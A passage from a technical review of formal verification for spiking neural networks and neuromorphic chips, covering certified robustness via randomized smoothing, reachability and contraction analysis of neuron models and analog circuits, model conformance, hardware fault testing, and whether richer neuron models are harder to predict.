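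Training with the bounds did not always help. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, the convolutional network's error rate under the weakest attack rose from 19.7% to 22.0%. All of these figures come from attacks, and a stronger attack might succeed more often. They are not certified accuracies, which give the share of test images for which a method proves the correct label.

Liang and colleagues explain why their bounds do not give such a certificate. For inputs that already consist of spikes, they let the spikes vary only at a few randomly chosen positions, about 12 of the 2,312 in each time step for one dataset. The bounds cover every pattern at those positions, but an adversary could choose 12 others. For ordinary images, the network turns brightness into random spikes, and in principle any spike pattern can occur.

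The obstacle for spike inputs may not be fundamental. If an adversary can change any 12 spikes, the potential of a first-layer neuron can rise by at most the sum of the 12 largest increases that single changes could cause. A verifier could use this limit without choosing the positions of the changes in advance. The bound would probably be very loose, because it would let the adversary choose a different set of 12 changes for each neuron.

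### Certificates from random spikes

*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Rate Encoded Spiking Neural Networks* (Mukhoty, AlQuabeh et al., 2024) uses the randomness of rate coding to certify robustness. The method averages the network's label probabilities over many random encodings of the same image and picks the label with the highest average. This technique, called randomized smoothing, was already used for conventional networks, usually with added noise, but in a rate-coded network the encoding already makes the input noisy.

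Why it works is easiest to see with one time step. To encode a pixel of brightness 0.50, a program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and emits a spike if the number is below 0.50. If an adversary raises the brightness to 0.51, the same random number gives a different result only if it falls between 0.50 and 0.51, which has a 1% chance. For a whole image, the chance that any spike differs is at most d, the sum of the sizes of all the brightness changes, so the probability of each label can change by at most d.

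Suppose the network gives the label "cat" for 80% of encodings, so any other label gets at most 20%. After the change, "cat" still has a probability of at least 0.8 − d and any other label at most 0.2 + d, so "cat" wins as long as d is below 0.3. In general, the winning label stays the same as long as d is below q − 0.5, where q is its probability before the change.

With several time steps, the adversary's change affects every step. Mukhoty and colleagues prove that the limit is at least

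(q − 0.5) / (T · 3^(T−1))

for T steps. With the four steps they used, the divisor is 108. They note that this shrinks very quickly with T and that a tighter analysis might improve it.

The argument above gives a better limit. At each of the T steps, the chance that any spike differs is at most d, so over all the steps it is at most T · d. The probability of each label therefore changes by at most T · d, and the winning label still wins if d is below (q − 0.5)/T. For four steps, the divisor is 4 instead of 108, which makes the certified changes 27 times as large for the same network.

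Nobody can calculate q exactly, so Mukhoty and colleagues ran the network 100 times on each image and used a 99% confidence lower bound on q. The table shows the share of test images that the network labelled correctly and that had at least the stated q. The last two columns give the total brightness change that the certificate covers, measured in the 255 brightness steps of a normal digital image.

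| Lower limit on q | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 | Covered change, divisor 108 | Covered change, divisor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72.5% | 51.4% | 0.2 | 6.4 |
| 70% | 67.6% | 46.7% | 0.5 | 12.8 |
| 80% | 60.3% | 41.0% | 0.7 | 19.1 |
| 90% | 49.7% | 33.5% | 0.9 | 25.5 |
| 95% | 37.0% | 24.5% | 1.1 | 28.7 |

CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet-100 of larger ones in a hundred. The networks have eight convolutional layers for CIFAR-10 and 34 layers for ImageNet-100, which makes them by far the largest spiking networks in this section with certified accuracies.

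With the published divisor, the certificates in the first four rows do not cover even the smallest possible change to a digital image, which is one step in one pixel. Those in the last row cover it for 37.0% of the CIFAR-10 images. With the divisor of 4, the same measurements certify that 37.0% of the images keep their correct label when the changes add up to 28 steps, for example one step in each of 28 pixels. The table stops at 95% because, with 100 runs, the 99% limit on q is only 95.5% even if every run gives the same label.

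With either divisor, the certified changes are much smaller than those used in attacks. In the attacks on CIFAR-10, each of an image's 3,072 brightness values could change by up to eight steps, for a total of up to 24,576 steps. Under the strongest attack, a rate-coded network without special training classified 37.4% of images correctly, compared with 0.1% for a network that receives the exact brightness values at every time step. This suggests that the rate-coded network resists much larger changes than anyone has certified, but a better attack could lower its accuracy.

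The certificate applies to the winning label over all random encodings, so a device that runs the network once per image may still give another label by chance. Averaging several runs makes this less likely. It also improved accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 79.6% with one run to 83.2% with ten, but each extra run takes more time and energy. *Improving Generalization and Robustness in SNNs Through Signed Rate Encoding* (2025) proposes reducing the randomness by centring the pixel values on their mean and using signed spikes.

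### What a stable label leaves open

A program that labels every image "3" is robust, because no change to an image alters its answer. A robustness proof is therefore of little use without evidence that the label is correct, and nobody knows the correct label of a new image in advance. Certified accuracy helps by counting only test images that the program labels correctly, but it is weak evidence of how the program will handle images from a different camera or images that show no digit.

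A budget can also exclude changes that matter in practice. A person hardly notices when a handwritten digit moves one pixel to the side, but the move changes many pixels along the digit's edges from black to white, and the total far exceeds the budgets in the proofs above. A network could keep its label under every shift of two spikes and still fail whenever the digit is slightly out of place.

Proving robustness for individual images doesn't guarantee it for the whole network. Seong and colleagues proved robustness for 11 of 14 images with their smallest latency-coded network. If those 14 had been a random sample, the true share of robust images could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 95%. A network that uses more than one label can't be robust at every input, because somewhere between a "3" and an "8" there must be images where a small change switches the answer.

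Like abductive explanations, these proofs depend on the neurons' starting potentials. The constraints of Seong and colleagues, the constraints for the spiking controllers, and the bounds of Liang and colleagues all set every potential to zero before the first step. A neuromorphic sensor that runs all day may still hold potential from the previous sound or image when the next one arrives. In the two-step example with b's weight at 0.05, no single change to the input could make the neuron fire. But if the neuron starts with a leftover potential of 0.5, it reaches 0.25 + 0.6 = 0.85 at step 1 and 0.425 + 0.6 = 1.025 at step 2, so it fires on the original input.

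## How can guarantees reach continuous dynamics and the physical chip?

The proofs for trained networks assume exact weights and discrete time steps. In an analog neuron, the potential changes continuously, and the time constant and threshold each lie within a range. A guarantee for the chip therefore needs a proof that holds for every value in those ranges, plus evidence that the real circuits stay within them.

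### Following a set of potentials through time

Reachability analysis can provide such a proof. For a differential equation with uncertain parameters, it repeats three steps:

1. Enclose all the possible current states in a simple shape, such as an interval.
2. Advance the shape by a short time, making it large enough to contain the result for every permitted parameter value.
3. If part of the shape may have crossed a threshold, split the analysis. In one branch the neuron has fired and reset, and in the other it has not fired yet.

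Suppose an LIF neuron starts at 0 and receives a drive of 1.2, so dV/dt = (1.2 − V)/τ. Its time constant τ is between 18 and 22 milliseconds, and its threshold is between 0.9 and 1.1. In the first millisecond, the potential rises at a rate of at most 1.2/18, so it ends no higher than 0.067. It therefore rises at a rate of at least (1.2 − 0.067)/22 and ends no lower than 0.051. The exact range is 0.053 to 0.065, so the computed interval is slightly too wide. Because each step starts from the previous step's interval, this error can accumulate.

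The LIF equation has an exact solution, so here we can calculate the tightest possible interval at any time:

| Time | Potential, if the neuron has not fired | Has it fired? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 0.72 to 0.80 | no |
| 30 ms | 0.89 to 0.97 | perhaps |
| 40 ms | 1.01 to 1.07 | perhaps |
| 50 ms | 1.08 to 1.13 | perhaps |
| 55 ms | 1.10 to 1.14 | yes |

The first spike can come as early as 18 · ln(1.2/0.3) = 25.0 milliseconds or as late as 22 · ln(1.2/0.1) = 54.7 milliseconds. If the reset returns the potential to 0, the fastest neuron fires again at 49.9 milliseconds, before the slowest has fired once. At 52 milliseconds the analysis must therefore follow branches with no spikes, one spike and two spikes.

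The later branches are tighter if the parameters stay constant. Only the fastest neuron can fire at 25.0 milliseconds, so if mismatch is the only source of error, its parameters stay fixed and its second spike must come at 49.9 milliseconds. If the parameters can change after each reset, as temporal noise allows, the second spike may come at any time up to 79.6 milliseconds.

Five such neurons have overlapping windows, so they can fire in up to 5! = 120 orders, and the analysis may have to follow each one. Measuring τ as 20 milliseconds and the threshold as 1, each to within 1%, would shrink the window to between 34.5 and 37.2 milliseconds. Neurons designed to fire 5 milliseconds apart would then always fire in the same order.

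*Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) explains that this kind of analysis treats disturbances as a set of possible values without assigning them probabilities. The guarantee covers even the least likely combination, but someone has to supply the limits on the disturbances. The computation can also run backward from the forbidden states. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that this separates starting states that are guaranteed safe from those without that guarantee.

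### What researchers have proved about analog circuits

Engineers were already using such methods on analog circuits in the early 2000s, and by 2008 there was enough work for a survey. *Applications of Polyhedral Computations to the Analysis and Verification* describes a tunnel-diode oscillator. The tool PHAVer started with a current of 0.6 milliamperes and all diode voltages between 0.42 and 0.52 volts, then computed how this whole set of states evolved over one cycle. When the current returned to 0.6 milliamperes, all the possible voltages were well inside the starting range. Every later cycle must also return to that range, so computing one cycle proves that the circuit oscillates forever.

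*Formal Verification of Full-Wave Rectifier* (2009) reports a similar analysis of a circuit that turns alternating current into direct current. *Towards Verification of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) cites a 2011 paper that used reachability analysis on phase-locked loops, circuits that keep one signal in step with another.

When these proofs model individual transistors, the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of transistors, which limits the size of the circuits they can cover. In *Verifying nonlinear analog and mixed-signal circuits with inputs*, Fan, Meng and colleagues (2018) verified several logic gates as analog circuits with continuous voltages. In their first model, each transistor has three operating regions, each with its own equations. An inverter has two transistors and so nine combinations of regions, of which seven can occur. A NOR gate has four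 transistors and 81 combinations, and a circuit with 20 transistors would have about 3.5 billion. Fan and colleagues avoided this growth by smoothing the boundaries between regions, which reduced the NOR gate to two differential equations, though very complicated ones.

Proofs for an inverter and a NOR gate show that the output never exceeds 1.32 volts if it starts between 1.15 and 1.20 volts. The proofs took between 9 and 21 seconds for the inverter and about 17 minutes for the NOR gate. An OR gate, with two more transistors and a different starting range, took up to 38 minutes. Each proof covers only one input signal, such as a steady ramp, so a comparable proof for a neuron circuit would hold for only one train of input spikes.

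Fan and colleagues also fed the output of an OR gate back to its input, which makes a simple memory. A short input pulse can leave this circuit near 0.6 volts for a while before it settles at 0 or 1. In that case, the computed range of voltages grew to several thousand volts. The range was still correct, since it contained every voltage the circuit could reach, but it was too wide to be useful. A neuron circuit that lingers just below its threshold could cause the same problem.

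They had partly developed C2E2, the tool they used, so their 2018 comparison with other tools may favour it. They transferred four circuit models to a rival tool, Flow\*, and none completed. CORA, a MATLAB toolbox, needed 222 seconds to follow the inverter for a tenth of a second of model time. Linear equations are easier for such tools. The widely used SpaceEx handles only linear equations, and Althoff et al., in *ARCH-COMP18 Linear Dynamics*, describe a version of CORA's basic algorithm for it. LIF neurons follow linear equations between spikes, and tools for such equations can handle more than 200 variables, but the spikes remain the bottleneck.

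Another approach accepts approximate answers. The solver dReal and the reachability tool dReach, which is based on the same idea, look for a run that reaches a forbidden state, but allow a small error δ in the constraints. If a neuron's potential peaks at 0.9995, the threshold is 1 and δ is 0.001, the solver may falsely report that the neuron can fire. But if it reports that no solution exists, the neuron certainly stays silent. *Parameter Synthesis for Cardiac Cell Hybrid Models Using Delta-Decisions* (2014) applied this approach to models of heart cells.

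Industrial teams often leave out the analog equations. *Analogous Alignments* (2024) describes the formal verification of a block with digital and analog parts, using a simplified behavioural model in place of the analog circuits. To limit the number of states, the team used k-induction, which proves that a property holds for the first k steps and that whenever it holds for k consecutive steps, it also holds for the next. The work uncovered several bugs. The proof was exhaustive for the model, but it did not establish that the analog circuits behave like the model.

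### Proofs about neuron equations

Reachability tools have also enclosed the behaviour of single spiking neurons. RWTH Aachen's *Spiking neuron model II*, a test problem for Flow\*, has two variables, the membrane potential v and a recovery variable u that follows it more slowly. When v reaches 40 − 0.1u, v resets to −53 + 0.04u and u rises by 20. Flow\* enclosed every run for 200 time units, starting with v between −50.5 and −49.5 and u between −0.5 and 0.5. Two of these neurons would have four variables, and Chen, Sankaranarayanan and Ábrahám noted in *Flow\* 1.2* that many other tools had difficulty with more than four in nonlinear systems with jumps, because they enclose states in plain boxes.

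*How to Learn a Model Checker* (2017) uses a related neuron with the same number of variables to train a program on 10,000 or 20,000 sampled states. The program predicts whether a given state leads to an unsafe one, which may be quick but is not a proof. *Hybrid Automata and ε-Analysis on a Neural Oscillator* (2012) covers one excitatory and one inhibitory neuron and replaces their smooth response curve with simpler pieces. It notes that reachability through a limited number of jumps is decidable for automata defined by polynomials.

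The FitzHugh-Nagumo model describes a nerve or heart cell with two variables. Its equations produce the spike themselves, so it needs no artificial reset. It simplifies the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which describes the electrical currents through a nerve cell's membrane. The University of Illinois provides an enclosure of the FitzHugh-Nagumo model's runs, computed with C2E2. *Existence of periodic solutions of the FitzHugh-Nagumo equations for an explicit range* (2015) proves that the equations have solutions that repeat forever. A computer carried out the proof with intervals instead of rounded numbers, so rounding errors cannot invalidate it.

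No comparable reachability proof is easy to find for the full Hodgkin-Huxley model or for the transistor circuit of a silicon neuron. The BrainScaleS-2 neuron is a demanding target because its intended equations contain an exponential term and a second variable, and each neuron has 24 analog settings of its own. Grübl, Billaudelle and colleagues, who describe this neuron in *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2020), checked its circuits by simulation.

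### Avoiding the list of firing orders

Contraction analysis looks for proof that any two runs of a system with the same input move closer together. If they do, one simulation is enough to describe every run, because all the others lie within a shrinking distance of it. For smooth equations, the test uses the Jacobian, a matrix that shows how a small change in each variable affects the rate of change of every variable. We average this matrix with its mirror image across the diagonal and find the largest eigenvalue. Fan and colleagues prove that if this number never exceeds γ, then

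distance at time t ≤ starting distance · e^(γt)

This bound encloses the states around a simulation whether γ is positive or negative. The system contracts if γ is negative.

The equations that the University of Illinois gives for the FitzHugh-Nagumo model provide an example:

- du/dt = −u³ − 0.9u² − 0.9u − v + s(t)
- dv/dt = u − 2v

Here u is the fast variable, v the slow one and s the stimulus. Averaging cancels the off-diagonal entries, −1 and 1, and leaves the diagonal entries −3u² − 1.8u − 0.9 and −2. The first has a maximum of −0.63, at u = −0.3. This is larger than −2, so γ is −0.63, and after five time units the distance between any two runs is at most about 4% of what it was at the start.

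Under a constant stimulus, all runs therefore approach the same resting state, so the cell cannot fire repeatedly. With these parameter values, the model is much easier to enclose than a cell that keeps firing. A circuit that oscillates on its own, such as a pacemaker, cannot contract in this sense, because two copies that start out of step stay out of step under a constant input.

Between spikes, an LIF neuron contracts with γ = −1/τ, so the potentials of two copies with the same input converge. A reset can undo this instantly. If one copy has a potential of 0.99 when the other reaches the threshold of 1, the second drops to 0 and the distance between them grows from 0.01 to 0.99. The analysis therefore has to use a quantity that a single spike changes only slightly.

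Suppose the five neurons with 120 possible firing orders drive a motor. Each spike adds the same amount to the motor's speed, which decays with a time constant of 500 milliseconds. The neurons do not affect one another, and we count only their first spikes. Moving a spike from one end of its 30-millisecond window to the other changes its later effect on the speed by at most 1 − e^(−30/500), or about 6%. Once all five have fired, we therefore know the speed to within about 6%, whatever the order. This argument would fail if the neurons inhibited one another, because the order could then determine whether some of them fire at all.

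A similar argument works in a feedback loop. Suppose a quantity x grows by 10% of its value per second if nothing corrects it. A leakless neuron accumulates x over time and fires when the total reaches a threshold Δ. Each spike resets the total to zero and reduces x by 0.3. A second neuron does the same for negative x, with spikes that raise x by 0.3. Between spikes, x grows by 0.1 times the accumulated total, or exactly 0.1 · Δ. If Δ is 1, a large x therefore rises by 0.1 and falls by 0.3 in every cycle until it is within 0.3 of zero, where it stays.

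If mismatch and noise put the threshold anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2, with a new value after each spike, the rise per cycle is between 0.08 and 0.12. This is still less than the fall, and x ends up within 0.34 of zero. The proof does not depend on the exact threshold or the spike times. A leak weakens the guarantee, because a leaky neuron never fires if x is small, so x must grow before anything corrects it.

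*Analysis of a Simple Neuromorphic Controller for Linear Systems* (2024) develops this kind of result for controllers based on LIF neurons. It relates the threshold, the leak and the size of the corrective push to how close the system is guaranteed to get to the target. *Robust stabilization with spiking neuronal communication* (2026) divides a control loop whose signals are carried by spikes into two connected parts, the continuous system with its controller and the spike-based signalling. It studies the stability of each part, then combines the results.

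For larger networks, Huang, Fan and colleagues bound how strongly a change in each cell's input can affect its state in *Invariant Verification of Nonlinear Hybrid Automata Networks of Cardiac Cells*. They use these bounds to build a much smaller model whose runs determine how wide the enclosure around a simulation of the whole network must be. Their networks consist of heart cells, so applying the method to an analog spiking network would require such bounds for its own circuits, including their thresholds.

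### Comparing the model with the chip

All these proofs assume that the model includes everything the circuit does. Quintana and colleagues built a simulator called ARCANA from the circuit equations of the DYNAP-SE chip and compared its output with measurements. They adjusted the simulated parameters until one neuron's membrane trace under constant input closely matched the chip's. The match was less close for inputs through synapses, and the mean squared error was about ten times as large for an inhibitory synapse as for an excitatory one. They suspect the mismatch comes from unwanted capacitances in the layout, which the simulator leaves out, or from the much smaller voltages that synaptic inputs produce.

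They also trained a small network in ARCANA, with 256 inputs and two output neurons, to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and included mismatch in the synaptic weights during training. On the chip, it classified 99.11% of 2,115 test images correctly, with 19 mistakes. This is good evidence that the simulator is useful for design, but a proof requires a bound on the largest error, not the average. A trace that misses by 30 millivolts at one point in 1,000 and matches at the rest has the same mean squared error as one that misses by about 1 millivolt everywhere, but the 30-millivolt error could cause a spike.

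A proof needs the model to be reachset conformant, meaning that the set of outputs the model can produce contains every output of the real system, for every permitted input and at every time. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) states that this condition is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to the system. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) applies the idea to hybrid automata with linear dynamics, a form that LIF networks share. Its method searches for the model with the smallest reachable sets that still enclose all the measurements.

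For example, the ideal neuron with a drive of 1.2, a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a threshold of 1 first fires at 35.8 milliseconds. Suppose the circuit's measured spike times range from 34 to 38 milliseconds. If only the threshold varies in the model, it must range from 0.981 to 1.021 to reproduce those times. A proof for that whole range covers every measured run, but the next run could fire at 38.5 milliseconds, which the proof doesn't cover. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* says that measurements can check conformance for the given samples but cannot prove it in general.

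Comparing a chip's spikes with its model's requires a tolerance in time as well as in voltage. If the chip fires one millisecond later than the model, their potentials differ by almost the whole threshold during that millisecond. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) limits the differences in both timing and value, and searches for runs that break either limit. With a tolerance of one millisecond, the late spike counts as a match, but the proof about the model must also hold when spikes come a millisecond late.

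Designers can estimate manufacturing variation before the chip exists. Grübl and colleagues used Monte Carlo simulation, which adds random manufacturing errors, on circuits of BrainScaleS-2. By reusing the same random numbers, they could recreate the same imperfect circuit and work on it repeatedly, as they would on a physical one. They calibrated 128 simulated synapse drivers, the circuits that pass incoming spikes to a row of synapses, by searching for the best of 16 offset-correction settings for each driver. The same procedure on 128 manufactured drivers gave a very similar distribution of remaining errors. They caution that the method depends on the quality of the manufacturer's transistor models.

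### Factory tests and monitors

Some chips have defects that models of ordinary variation don't include. Spyrou, Stratigopoulos and colleagues (2025) describe the usual fault models in *On the Trustworthiness of Spiking Neural Networks and Neuromorphic Systems*. A dead neuron never fires, a saturated one fires continuously even without input, and others fire at the wrong times. A synapse may be dead or have the wrong weight. In the experiments they review, saturated neurons did by far the most damage.

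A factory has only a few seconds to test each chip, so it needs a small set of inputs that reveal as many of these faults as possible. Some methods choose images that the network only just classifies correctly. If the two most active output neurons fire 12 and 11 times, a fault that removes two spikes from the first changes the label, whereas the same fault would go unnoticed if they fired 20 and 3 times. Other methods optimize an artificial input so that it activates all the neurons and the effects of faults reach the output. Coverage is measured only against the faults that engineers listed, so a test with nearly 100% coverage may still miss an unlisted fault, such as a neuron whose threshold is 12% too high.

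Chip designers often call this kind of testing "verification". *Design and Development of a Neuromorphic Silicon Suite* (2026) reports the functional verification of four circuit blocks, including a randomized LIF neuron, with 99 hand-chosen test cases in simulation, all of which passed. The tests include edge cases such as a membrane potential at its upper limit, but they don't prove that the blocks behave correctly for every input. Calibration also serves as a test, because it succeeds only if all the circuits involved work. Schmidt and colleagues used it to find and exclude faulty components on BrainScaleS-1.

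A monitor keeps checking while the chip is in use. Engineers can write the property in signal temporal logic, which makes statements about measured quantities over time. For example,

G ( input spike → F[0, 60 ms] output spike )

means that an output spike always follows an input spike within 60 milliseconds. For a property such as "the motor voltage stays below 5 volts", a monitor can also report the margin. If the highest voltage so far is 4.6, the margin is 0.4 volts, and a margin that shrinks from week to week may reveal drift before anything fails.

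Spyrou and colleagues describe a monitor that sits beside a neuron and counts its output spikes. The counter resets whenever an input spike arrives and raises an alarm if it overflows. It would catch a neuron that fires because of a stray current, but it would also raise false alarms for neurons meant to fire under a constant drive. After an alarm, the chip can switch off the saturated neuron, which reduces accuracy only slightly if the network has learned to tolerate missing neurons.

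Monitors don't need an accurate model, but they report only what has already happened. The monitor for the 60-millisecond rule cannot report a missing spike until 60 milliseconds have passed. If the controller must never fail, the system needs a reliable backup and enough time to recover after the alarm.

### How much evidence a test run provides

Repeated testing can support a numerical guarantee even if nobody has an accurate model. Suppose the chip fails with an unknown probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n. If p is so large that this probability is below 5%, we can reject it with 95% confidence. The limit is where (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which for large n gives

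p ≈ 3/n

To show that a chip fails less than once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure, or about 47,000 if the test plan allows one failure. With the timing that Quintana and colleagues used on DYNAP-SE, 50 milliseconds per image and 50 milliseconds of rest, 30,000 runs take 50 minutes. At the 80 microseconds per image that Arnold and colleagues reported for BrainScaleS-2, they take 2.4 seconds, not counting data transfer. Showing that a chip fails less than once in a million runs would take about three and a half days on DYNAP-SE and four minutes on BrainScaleS-2.

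*Statistical Model Checking* (2010) applies a sequential version of such testing to a mixed-signal circuit, an analog-to-digital converter. After each simulated run, the test determines whether there is enough evidence or another run is needed. The method could check properties that reachability analysis could not, such as whether the frequencies in the digital output matched those in the analog input. The simulations also showed that saturation, which reachability analysis had concentrated on, does not always spoil the conversion.

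The 3/n bound applies only to the chip tested and the test conditions. Thirty thousand runs at 20 °C provide little evidence about behavior at 40 °C. The runs must also be independent. If a leftover potential or a slowly drifting setting affects many runs in a row, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. A chip that learns during use changes after the test, so the bound may no longer apply to it.

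For manufacturing defects, the sample size is the number of chips tested, not the number of runs. If a tester spreads the 30,000 runs over 30 randomly chosen chips and sees no failure, up to 9.5% of the chips from that production line could still have a defect that makes them fail every time. Getting this figure below 1% would take about 300 chips.

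## Does greater biological fidelity make a system less predictable?

Designers of neuromorphic systems can choose a simple neuron model, such as the LIF neuron, or one that reproduces more of what living neurons do. The richer models can behave in more ways, which suggests a trade-off between biological fidelity and predictability. If two systems differed only in fidelity, an inspector who knew their inputs and settings equally well would predict the more faithful one less precisely.

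To isolate the effect of fidelity, we must compare systems that are alike in every other respect, including their hardware. A digital computer can simulate a very detailed neuron and get the same result every time, whereas an analog circuit of the simplest neuron varies from run to run because of its hardware.

Fidelity also has several parts, which designers can add independently. A model can come closer to biology by having more state variables, following more strongly nonlinear equations, firing partly at random, giving each neuron different properties, or changing its weights as it runs (plasticity). Plasticity clearly makes prediction harder, because a proof about the current weights may not hold after they change. The effects of the other four are less obvious.

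### A ladder of neuron models

The integrate-and-fire neuron has one state variable, a potential that adds up input and never decays. In the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron, this potential decays over time. The Izhikevich and adaptive exponential (AdEx) neurons have a second, slower variable that lets recent activity affect how readily the neuron fires. The Hodgkin-Huxley neuron has four variables: the membrane potential and three that describe how ion channels open and close.

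| Model | State variables | What it reproduces | What it adds to a verifier's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 1 | summing of inputs up to a threshold | adding up the weights of input spikes |
| LIF | 1 | fading of old inputs | the arrival time of every spike |
| Izhikevich | 2 | all 20 of Izhikevich's firing patterns | a squared term and a memory that outlasts the reset |
| AdEx | 2 | many recorded patterns, including bursts | an exponential term and a similar memory |
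| Hodgkin-Huxley | 4 | the shape of the spike and the currents behind it | products of several variables that change at very different speeds |

Billaudelle, Weis and colleagues (2022), in *An accurate and flexible analog emulation of AdEx neuron dynamics in silicon*, give the AdEx equations, here with simplified symbols:

C · dV/dt = −G · (V − E) + G · D · exp((V − H)/D) − w + I

τ · dw/dt = a · (V − E) − w

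The first line adds an exponential term and an adaptation current w to the LIF equation. The exponential term is tiny while the potential V is well below the soft threshold H. Above H, it grows very quickly and produces the steep rise of the spike, with D determining how abrupt the rise is. The adaptation current opposes the input. After each spike, V returns to its reset value and w rises by a fixed amount b.

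The LIF neuron with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, a threshold of 1, a reset to 0 and a drive of 2 illustrates the effect of w. Each spike raises w by 0.2, which reduces the drive by the same amount. If we ignore the slow decay of w at first, the neuron fires after 13.9 milliseconds, and the next four spikes follow at intervals of 16.2, 19.6, 25.1 and 35.8 milliseconds. The fifth spike raises w to 1, so the remaining drive is too weak to reach the threshold until w decays.

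In a plain LIF neuron with a constant drive, the reset erases everything, so a proof about one interval covers all of them. Here w survives the reset, and a proof has to cover every value it can take. Those values can be easy to bound, though. The potential can cross the threshold only while the drive minus w is at least 1, so w is never above 1 just before a spike or above 1.2 just after it. If w decays with a time constant of 200 milliseconds, its average can stay at or below 1.2 only if the neuron fires at most

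1.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 s) = 30 times per second

on average. The neuron without adaptation fires 72 times per second. The second variable therefore makes individual spike times harder to calculate but allows a verifier to prove a much lower limit on long-run activity. The limit also holds if the drive changes over time, as long as it never exceeds 2.

Adding variables to each neuron enlarges the state space much more in a network than in a single neuron. A tool that divides each variable's range into 100 intervals needs 100 cells for one LIF neuron, 10,000 for an AdEx neuron and 100 million for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. For three connected neurons of each type, it needs a million, 10^12 and 10^24 cells. Researchers saw the same kind of growth in model checking when they added refractory periods to small circuits.

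More biological detail can also remove the need for an artificial reset. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, like the FitzHugh-Nagumo model, don't have one, so a verifier doesn't have to split its analysis at a jump. But the membrane potential still rises so steeply that one of two almost identical inputs can cause a spike while the other doesn't. Smoother equations don't guarantee a more predictable network either, because a more gradual spike onset narrows the flux tubes.

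### Leak, randomness and diversity

The leak is a biological detail that can make a neuron easier to predict. Suppose a leaky neuron has a threshold of 1 and a time constant of 20 milliseconds, and a stray current holds its potential at 0.1. The current alone never makes the neuron fire. Without the leak, the same current raises the potential by 0.1 every 20 milliseconds, so the neuron fires every 200 milliseconds even with no incoming spikes. The leak also limits how much history an inspector needs, since less than 1% of any leftover potential remains after 100 milliseconds. Without a leak, however, a verifier needs only the summed weights, as in the proofs of Seong and colleagues.

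Living neurons and synapses are unreliable, so randomness is another form of biological fidelity. It makes a single neuron less predictable, but not necessarily a group. If each of 100 independent neurons fires with a probability of 50%, nobody can predict which ones will fire, but the number that fire is between 35 and 65 in more than 99% of runs. Randomness can also help with a proof, as it did in the certificates of Mukhoty and colleagues.

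Differences between neurons can likewise make a group's total output steadier. Suppose 100 identical neurons have a threshold of 1 and a constant drive of 1.01. If the drive falls by 2%, to 0.99, they all stop firing. If their thresholds are instead spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, about 55 neurons fire before the change and 45 after it. The same disturbance now has a small effect on the total, although fewer neurons fire to begin with. Costa and De Luca's signal encoding on DYNAP-SE also benefited from such differences. However, verifying a diverse group requires knowing each threshold, or at least how the thresholds are distributed.

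### When mismatch changes the firing pattern

The neuron circuit described in *A Neuromodulable Current-Mode Silicon Neuron for Robust and Adaptive Neuromorphic Systems* provides direct evidence for a trade-off. It can fire either single spikes at regular intervals or rapid bursts of spikes separated by pauses. One setting switches it between these patterns. This imitates neuromodulation, in which substances such as dopamine change how living neurons respond.

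The circuit has three state variables, which can have time constants of about 9, 35 and 143 milliseconds. The fastest represents the membrane potential. Fast positive feedback starts a spike, and slower negative feedback ends it. Slow positive feedback can then start one spike right after another until the slowest variable builds up enough to end the burst.

The fast and slow positive feedbacks each have a threshold, and the order of the thresholds determines the firing pattern. If the slow threshold comes first, the neuron can burst. If the slow feedback acts only within the fast one's range, the neuron can fire only single spikes. A designer can read this order from a few steady-state curves without simulating a spike, so the richer behaviour is quite predictable in the ideal circuit.

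Mismatch can reverse the order of the two thresholds. If they were 20% apart by design and each varied independently by 10%, they would be in the wrong order in about 8% of neurons. Mendolia and colleagues estimated the real effect by simulating 200 samples for each pattern, using the chip manufacturer's statistics on manufacturing errors. They ran the simulations first with currents of picoamperes (trillionths of an ampere) and then with currents a thousand times as large.

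| Intended pattern | Currents | Neurons that fire | Neurons that keep the pattern | Variation in frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single spikes | picoamperes | 75–80% | all but a few of those that fire | 36% |
| Bursts | picoamperes | 75–80% | about half | 31% among bursting neurons |
| Single spikes | nanoamperes | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| Bursts | nanoamperes | 100% | 77% | 11% among bursting neurons |

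At the low currents, a few neurons meant to fire single spikes fired bursts instead, and many meant to burst fired rapid single spikes. An LIF neuron with the same errors might fire at the wrong rate or not at all, but it could not burst. A neuron that can produce two patterns can therefore also fail by producing the wrong one. Having two patterns did not make the frequencies much more variable, since their spread was similar in both modes.

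Raising the currents made the single-spike mode reliable, but 23% of the neurons meant to burst still fired slow single spikes. It also increases power use. A neuron draws about 3 nanowatts at rest with the settings used in the experiments, and a thousandfold increase in current at a fixed supply voltage would raise this to about 3 microwatts. A million resting neurons would then need about 3 watts instead of 3 milliwatts. Mendolia and colleagues also conclude from the results that there is a trade-off between energy and reliability.

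These figures come from simulations of a revised layout. Mendolia and colleagues did not use the test chip to measure mismatch because its 16 neurons share 12 control voltages, and each neuron needed different voltages to behave as intended. When they heated the chip from 5 °C to 45 °C, a bursting neuron went from four spikes per burst to two, so a proof of the spike count at one temperature would not hold at the other.

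### Rich patterns on calibrated neurons

Results from BrainScaleS-2 suggest that greater biological fidelity need not make a system less predictable. Billaudelle and colleagues programmed 128 of the chip's neurons to follow the AdEx equations and gave each a constant input current. An automatic calibration found suitable settings for every neuron, mostly using parameter values previously published for the mathematical model.

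Depending on these values, the neurons gradually fired more slowly, fired after a delay and then sped up, began with a burst, burst regularly with or without a delay, or fired briefly and then stopped. All 128 neurons reproduced the desired patterns, though the times and numbers of spikes deviated slightly. When Billaudelle and colleagues ran the circuits as LIF neurons, the intervals between spikes closely matched the equations across time constants that differed by a factor of 100.

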